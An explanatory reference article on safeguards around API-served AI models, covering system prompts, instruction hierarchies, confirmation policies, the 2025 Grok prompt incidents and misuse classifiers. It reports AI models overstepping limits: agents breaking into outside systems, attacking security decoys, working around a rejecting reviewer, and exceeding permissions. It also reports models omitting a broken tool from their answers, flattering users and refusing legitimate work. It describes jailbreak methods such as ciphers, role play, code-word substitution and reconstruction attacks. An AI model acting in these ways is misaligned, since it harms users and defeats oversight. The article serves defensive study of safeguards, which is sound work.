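# Safeguards around API-served AI models, and what the model itself must still be trained to do

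## What surrounds a model served through an API

A large language model uses billions of numbers, or parameters, to turn an input, usually text, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks and safeguards, calls these parameters weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. They encode both what the model knows and how it tends to behave.

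A developer can keep its model's weights on its own servers, or on those of a cloud partner, and let customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel over which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. This makes it a hosted model, or API-served model. The developer can also publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them, which makes it an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, training data and code are all public. Chat applications and APIs both count as closed, since users receive the model's answers but not its weights.

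The answers a user gets through an API depend on more than the model's weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as the entire hidden system that turns a user's text into output text, which may include pre-processing, one or more language models and post-processing. A provider unhappy with the output can therefore either train the model again, which changes its weights, or change the procedure around it.

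A disposition is a stable tendency carried in the model's weights, such as declining requests for weapon designs or flattering the user. A disposition gap is a difference between how the model tends to behave and how the provider wants it to. A deep disposition holds even under unusual prompts, over long tasks and after further training. A revisable layer is a safeguard outside the weights that the provider can change or remove without retraining the main model.

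In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with automated checks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those checks lifted. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and expected Fable 5 to score about the same, because the model was the same. The two products still differed greatly in what a hacker could get out of them, entirely because of the safeguards outside the weights.

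### The path of one request

Suppose an application built on a hosted model sends the model a question. Providers arrange their checks differently and run some at the same time, so the order described here is simplified.

The host first checks the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that access to the company's specialised cybersecurity models depends on the organisation and project it has approved, so naming the right model in the request is not enough. Such a check can only sort customers by what the host has on record. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) noted that OpenAI's identity check verified organisations, not individual users. Anthropic faced a harder version of this problem on June 12, 2026, when a US government order required it to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably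 verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The next safeguard is the usage limit, which caps how much an account can send in a given period. Requests over the cap fail regardless of their content. The limit protects the host's computing capacity and also slows down anyone whose plan needs thousands of attempts.

The host then places a system prompt before the user's input. It contains instructions from the provider, the application's developer, or both. The model receives it as text along with the rest of the conversation, so its effect depends on the model's disposition to follow it.

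An input check can screen a request before the model answers. A misuse classifier usually does this. It is a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If it suspects a particular user, it may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and the user sees none of the answer if the request fails them.

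The model itself runs only at this stage. It may answer, or it may refuse because training has made it inclined to. If it works as an agent, meaning that it can run commands or use other software over many steps, the host can also inspect its actions as they happen. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop what they flag.

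An output check examines what the model has produced. Its timing matters because many services stream an answer to the user piece by piece. OpenAI warns some customers that an error can arrive mid-stream, after the user has already read the beginning.

If a check flags the exchange, the host can block it or pass the request to another, usually less capable model, which is called fallback. Requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag go to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user when this happens. Its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. A host can also intervene without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's system card, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, disclosed one such restriction, under which the model still replied but gave deliberately weakened help. Anthropic expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. A customer has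 no sure way to know which parts of the system shaped an answer.

The last step comes after the answer has gone out, when a host that keeps records can look back over many requests from one account. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, and cuts off its access to GPT-5 if they continue past a set period, usually seven days. Because one organisation may have thousands of users, OpenAI asks application developers to attach a safety identifier, a stable code for the end user, to each request. OpenAI and the developer can then trace abuse to one user without penalising the rest. Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the provider does not store their requests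 and answers. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks that can stop individual requests.

### Why only the host can enforce these layers

All of those steps run on machines that the host controls. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machines and runs or writes the code around it. That person has no account with the developer and sends it no records. The developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but the downloader decides whether to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters valuable to release and trivial to disable.

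Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. They reviewed an earlier framework for frontier models and found that its main measures for medium-risk systems all depend on control of the interface between user and model. These measures are identity checks on users, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. They argue that once the weights are released, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, and a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. They therefore want developers to act earlier, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

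Published classifiers are still useful. Tse and colleagues expect them to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that downstream developers can build them into products. They do little to stop someone who wants to remove them. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* put the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

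Hosting also lets a provider withdraw a faulty update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which could not be rolled back. A fault found in it today would remain in every existing copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

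The same weights can be served through an API and also released for others to run. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observes that Z.ai can guard its own service, but anybody who runs the GLM weights elsewhere can strip out the protections. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages: vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, wider access and the API followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations. A hosted model also loses the protections around it if its weights are stolen or leaked.

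Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on examples they supply, without giving them the weights. Tse and colleagues note that this can override a hosted model's safety training too. However, the host still receives the customer's examples and can keep running its other checks around the altered model.

### Five kinds of disposition gap

A layer that makes up for one fault may be useless against another, so it helps to sort the faults first. The five kinds below and the four questions after them are a working scheme for this reference, not a standard classification. Others use different categories. For example, OpenAI plans its cyber safeguards around two pathways to harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions.

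The most obvious gap is a model helping with something it should refuse. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reported that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

A model can also handle a legitimate request in the wrong way, or under a policy the provider does not want, as in the GPT-4o update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a milder example, in which a user asks for an opinion on a haiku and the model praises it without mentioning that the syllable count is off. A filter for dangerous content would have no reason to stop that reply, but the habit is a problem when it is repeated across many conversations.

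Sometimes the harm lies in a pattern across requests that each look innocent. In another example from the same report, a user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of a car with a key cylinder, and in a separate one which wires have to touch to start it. Together, the answers explain how to start a car without its key. But either question could come from a mechanic, and a model that refused to answer them would fail many mechanics.

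A model can also misjudge who is asking, even when the request is clear and complete. A question about the weak points of a country's defences against biological attack is useful both to the people who plan those defences and to someone who hopes to get past them. Anthropic makes the same observation about advanced work in cybersecurity and biology. The model has little besides the conversation to go on, and anyone can claim to work in a hospital laboratory, so it may believe an impostor or turn away a professional.

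The fifth gap is that the model itself may do something nobody authorised, even when the user means no harm. OpenAI tested for this after agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted decoys to find out whether a model would attack the security infrastructure around the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that these figures describe test conditions, not normal use. The tests also instructed the models to write exploits, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often a model would act this way during an ordinary office task.

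### Four questions to put to any layer

A safeguard can act only on the information it receives. An input check that reads one message at a time gets all of a blunt request for malware, but only half of the ignition problem. An account check has the customer's verified identity but not the conversation. To catch an agent acting outside its limits, a monitor needs the agent's actions and preferably its reasoning, since the final answer may not mention what the agent did along the way.

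A safeguard can prevent harm only if it detects the problem before the harm occurs. When a user requests dangerous instructions, the harm begins when they read the answer, so a check on the input is early enough but a review the following week is not. For a pattern that builds up over days, a weekly review may be early enough. Agents leave the least time to intervene, because deleting a file or breaking into someone else's server has already caused harm by the time an output check examines the agent's final message.

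When a safeguard flags a problem, the host can log it, delay or block the answer, route the request to another model, or close the account. The same alarm can lead to different results on different products. According to OpenAI, when its monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. A system prompt cannot take any of these steps if the model departs from its instructions.

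The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, so a good score on first attempts is weak evidence that a safeguard will stop a persistent attacker. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, a single method of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. It aims instead to make any that remain take so much time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A classifier's strength therefore depends partly on how well accounts are monitored. The model itself may also keep trying to get past a safeguard in order to take an unauthorised action. One OpenAI test begins just after an automatic reviewer has rejected an agent's command, and the agent fails if it retries a similar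 command or exploits a poor configuration to get around the reviewer.

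## Writing rules into the system prompt

A company can change a system prompt quickly and cheaply by editing its text, and the next conversation starts with the new version. But the prompt works only if the model follows it. If the prompt of a tax application forbids investment advice and the model gives some anyway, the user gets the advice unless another safeguard stops it.

Labels in the input mark which text came from the company and which from the user. These labels have no effect on their own, so the model has to learn during training what each one means and whose instruction to follow when instructions conflict.

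### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI calls its order of priority the instruction hierarchy. System messages rank first, followed by messages from the application's developer and then those from the user. Tool outputs, such as web pages or search results, rank last because a stranger may have written them.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) turns this order into a formal rule. It starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀. Each party's instructions define a set of acceptable responses, with C₁ for the system, C₂ for the developer, and so on down the ranking. At each step, the model keeps only the remaining responses that also satisfy the next party's instructions, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If no remaining response satisfies them, the model ignores those instructions, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

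If the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks what a pixel is, the model should give one of the many answers that satisfy both, such as one that describes a "picture element". If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for the PIN, no answer satisfies both, so the model should refuse.

Someone using a chat application can write only user messages, but an API customer can also write the developer message, which ranks higher. A rule in a prompt constrains that customer only if the provider puts it in the system message and the model actually ranks that message above the developer message.

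### Training the model to follow the ranking

A model can fail a test of the ranking because the task is too hard, even if it correctly identifies whose instructions take priority. It can also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, which would let it pass many tests but would annoy many customers.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI designed a training set to avoid both problems. The tasks are simple, such as including the word "kiwi" in a response, and a short program can check every answer. A second model without safety guardrails writes the lower-ranked message that tries to break the rule. It tests each draft on the model in training and revises it based on the result. Some tasks only look forbidden. In one, the prompt contains a password and states that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to share the password.

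The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on these tasks. Its average score across 16 tests of the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then put a written safety policy into the system prompt and tried difficult requests. The retrained model behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time, against 6.6% for the original, and stayed about as helpful. It was also safer than the original when both had the same policy. The training set left out jailbreaks because no simple program can grade them. The model had therefore learned to obey the higher-ranked party in general, beyond the cases it was trained on.

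The gains were uneven. In one set of conversations, the model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. An API customer who writes a developer message to get around the provider's rules creates this last kind of conflict. After the training, the model also won fewer comparisons of answer quality against an older OpenAI model (66%, down from 71%) and scored lower on a measure of user preference.

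Guo and colleagues also tested whether better prompting could replace retraining. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. The retrained model gained little robustness from such additions and lost more capability than the original did, and some additions reduced both.

By September 2026, OpenAI's models resisted nearly every attack in its own test of whether users can override system or developer instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of these attacks, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts the failure rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.05%. The attacks are generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. A high score is therefore good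 evidence that a model resists attacks like the ones in training, but weaker evidence that it would resist a method nobody has tried yet.

Instructions hidden in tool output remain harder to resist. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 attacks collected from its public contests and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. It estimated that an attacker would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, versus 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which average over single queries, but allowing repeated attempts is realistic because an attacker could send 15 emails.

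### Testing a confirmation policy

An agent that can spend money or send email needs rules for when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI writes these rules into a confirmation policy, which lists actions that need the user's approval, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company supplies the policy in the system message so that it can update the rules quickly when a problem appears. Developers can also supply their own confirmation rules to suit their products.

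OpenAI tested its models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces that had applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The testers made mistakes easy to make, for instance by giving ambiguous instructions or placing similar files side by side, but every task could still be finished safely. The table gives the percentage of misaligned outcomes for two of the models.

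| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakening security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
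| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy removed more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes without OpenAI having to retrain the model, but only about an eighth of Astra's. On this test, the policy did not make up for the difference between the models. Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes without the policy was 3.4%, lower than that of any of the three GPT-5.6 models with it (5.7% to 8.0%).

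The policy nearly closed the gap between the two models on purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time, compared with 6.8% for Astra without it. On data exfiltration, the policy closed only about half of the gap and had no measurable effect on Astra. A likely reason is that purchases are easier to recognise, because the agent reaches a payment page and the rule clearly applies. Data can leak through an email that looks like a normal part of the job, and a rule about asking first doesn't help if the agent sees nothing to ask about. If that is right, training has to improve the agent's judgement of what counts as a leak.

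The test has several weaknesses as evidence. The system card gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these results, so Astra's fall from 3.4% to 3.0% and its rise from 4.3% to 4.5% could both be chance. Astra also started with so few failures that no prompt could have removed many. The two models differ in far more than their training on risky actions, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to what that training adds. Because the testers designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, the percentages do not estimate how often an agent makes them in ordinary work.

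OpenAI had trained both models to follow confirmation policies, so GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement shows what a prompt can do for a model with that training. The same prompt might do much less for a model without it, and the experiment didn't test one.

With earlier models, OpenAI relied on extra cautionary prompting to stop agents from overwriting users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without that prompting, partly so that the model could work more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on finishing the task without overwriting anything.

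The prompt remains useful for problems that turn up late. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents built on Astra. Before the launch, testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and tested again. The changes fixed the problems in the scenarios it tried, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

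### Grok and the faulty prompts of 2025

A model that reliably follows its system prompt will also follow a bad one. Elon Musk's company xAI had this problem several times in 2025 with its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X.

In February, users found a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

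The May incident was more visible. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that the episode lasted a few hours. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

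In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own software. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had added old, discarded instructions to the model's input. Dataconomy listed "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post" among the lines at fault. A bot with the second instruction will answer an extremist post in an extremist tone. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and restored the account that Saturday.

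xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, in a passage that Wccftech quoted. That is a fair account of what changed on July 7, but it lets the model off too lightly. An instruction to match the tone of a post does not require anyone to praise Hitler, and a model with a firmer disposition against doing so could have followed the rest of the prompt and stopped there. Musk himself complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, offered another explanation in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He argued that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. On his view, a company that loosens one rule cannot be sure what else it has loosened.

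Because anyone with access can edit the system prompt, xAI could undo each mistake within hours, far sooner than it could have retrained Grok. But that same ease of editing let one change in the middle of the night alter every reply, and in July a great many people read the results during the 16 hours the faulty prompt was live.

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which lets outsiders notice bad instructions, as users had in February. In July, users spotted a line telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the line on the day xAI took the bot offline. But publishing a prompt helps only as far as it matches what the model receives. xAI traced the July failure to instructions that a separate piece of code had brought back, and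 a reader checking the official file could easily have missed them.

### What belongs in a prompt

Prompts are well suited to facts that change after training. A model cannot learn today's date or which tools an application gives it from its weights, so the request has to include both.

System prompt rules also work well for adjusting how a model interacts with users. OpenAI designed Astra to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result, so it sometimes stops when the user expected it to continue. OpenAI gives developers sample prompts for adjusting this, since a legal research tool and a coding assistant may well want different settings. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok 4's system prompt because the model had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering some open-ended questions, and the company wanted to discourage this (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching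 for Musk's views*, 2025).

The system prompt is a good place for rules that vary between businesses. A shop may want its assistant to avoid discussing competitors, and a bank may want approval for every payment, so no single trained rule would suit both. A developer can also state in the prompt that the users are hospital staff, but the prompt doesn't verify that claim. A system prompt can't catch misuse spread over several conversations, because each conversation starts with the same text and no information about the others.

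Even a suitable rule fails if the developer leaves it out. OpenAI's own products all carry a standard developer prompt meant to stop the model from misleading users about its work, but a company building on the API has to write its own version or do without. OpenAI tests its models without this prompt, which gives some idea of how they behave for a company that does without it. In one test, the model received tasks that would normally need a web search, but with a broken search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final answer 77.8% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 1.6% for Astra. A developer who forgot the prompt would therefore have had a serious problem with Sol but hardly any with Astra. A provider can reduce this risk by putting essential rules in the system message, as OpenAI does with its confirmation policy.

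Models also follow instructions less well as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found this in simulated long conversations that used constraints from real ones. When a model had to follow several constraints at once, its accuracy fell by more than 40%. The constraints came from users, so the results apply only indirectly to system prompts, which rank above user instructions. They are still a warning to developers whose prompts contain dozens of rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a mid-task correction as a new goal and lost track of earlier limits.

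OpenAI's tests of dots found a similar weakness in Astra. Each agent worked through a chain of tasks in which its permissions changed, often without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for going beyond the agent's permissions when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations were severe, and a typical one was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. The agents had a confirmation policy throughout, but many of the limits could not have been written into any policy in advance, and the agents had to work them out from business records and earlier decisions.

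Finally, some users will argue with the prompt, claim an authority they do not have, or paste in a fake system message. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to try, and those who broke a given combination of model and task shared a bounty, usually of $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the version trained on the ranking, although they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained version and 33 against the original. The success rate fell to 7.1% when the researchers also had the same model review each answer for broken rules before it counted.

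## Building classifiers that read requests and answers

In Guo and colleagues' last test, a model reviewed each answer for broken rules before the answer counted. A provider could do this for every answer it serves, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a reviewer as capable as the main model could double the cost. Researchers working on misuse classifiers therefore try to get most of that protection for much less money, without blocking many harmless requests.

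### From written rules to a trained classifier

In early 2025, Anthropic published a method for this, Constitutional Classifiers, as a defence against universal jailbreaks that extract detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since developed a successor that uses largely the same training method.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and restricted content. Their chemical-weapons constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but restricts help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of certain chemicals. The researchers consider the permitted categories essential for limiting refusals. A classifier that had seen only examples of dangerous chemistry might learn to block chemistry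 in general.

The rules do not filter anything directly. The researchers use them to generate training examples, in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
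3. A model reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones.
4. The researchers add a pool of harmless material from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like.

They then train two language models on this data, an input classifier that judges the request and an output classifier that judges the answer without receiving the request. The input classifier also learns to block requests that set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier could not decode such an answer without the request.

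The output classifier runs while the main model is writing. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

To train it, the researchers take an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. They then minimise

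L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T.

Here p is the classifier's estimate after the first T′ tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. Including it helps keep training stable, and λ sets its weight.

The service ends an answer after a single high score, even if later scores would be low. During training, the researchers therefore gradually change p from the score at the current token to the highest score so far, which matches how the service uses the classifier.

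### Results of the 2025 version

Anthropic first tested a prototype that was too strict to deploy, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a margin of error from 3,200 to 7,400.

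No report got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six answers in full detail across all their reports. One report appeared to succeed only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the better reports exploited the grading by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

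The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks worked about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the classifiers. But the participants had already reworded their questions to get past safeguards, which probably explains why even the unprotected model so rarely gave a harmful answer. This makes the test weak evidence about the value of refusal training in general.

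To make a version it could deploy, Anthropic built the classifiers from a smaller model, added many more permitted categories and adjusted the thresholds. Its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a rise that was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on harmless chemistry questions.

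Anthropic then opened a public demo for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later described the demo as a bug bounty that found one universal jailbreak, but the earlier bounty on the prototype had found none.

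Successful methods in the demo included ciphers, role play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". The demo was easier to beat than a real service in two ways. Participants could check each answer with an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a host can normally update them once it notices an attack.

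### Judging the answer together with the request

Replacing a chemical's name with "water" works because the output classifier has no information about the substitution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad ways around the 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to put them together and answer. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavourings".

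These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

An exchange classifier judges the answer in the context of the request, which can help catch harmful answers written in code. It assesses the request first, then keeps checking as the model writes. For example, a recipe that uses food flavourings looks innocent unless the classifier also reads the message that defined the flavourings as code words.

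The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, found 13 in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half as many per query. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to check the answers.

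### Screening cheaply first

A classifier cascade reduces compute by running a small classifier on every exchange and a more accurate one only on the exchanges the first one flags. The second classifier can clear false alarms without the user noticing, so the first can be small and flag too many exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic to it. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and had about the same rate of vulnerabilities. Part of the saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which would have reduced compute threefold by itself.

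No one in the bounty found an attack that got fully detailed answers to every question past this cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using a lot of effort and automated tools. When a bounty finds no universal jailbreak, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on who took part and how long they tried.

### Using the model's own activations

The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, because a second language model had to process every exchange. A linear probe avoids most of this by using numbers that the main model has already computed. As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, and passes them to the next layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

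p = σ(Wᵀψ + b).

In this formula, ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

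Training a probe to work in real time is harder, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. If a conversation begins with ordinary chemistry and ends with a weapon, its label is "harmful", so simple training would teach the probe to flag ordinary chemistry. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word cannot set off an alarm. They also give the most weight in training to the places where the probe scores highest. Training then barely penalizes a low score on the harmless opening, but heavily penalizes a high score in a harmless conversation.

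The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, when both were set to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, but the two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

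The final system uses the probe as its first stage. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also judges the exchange, and the final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

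The table compares the four designs, with the cost of the 2025 design set to 100.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

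The lower cost is the most certain of these gains. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the main model, based on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Two published abstracts of *Constitutional Classifiers++* report different cost savings. The one on the poster page of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports a 5.4-fold reduction and 0.036% refusals, which match the figures for the cascade without probes. Cunningham and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings covers the final system and reports a 40-fold reduction and 0.05% refusals, as does the full paper. Both reductions are relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs.

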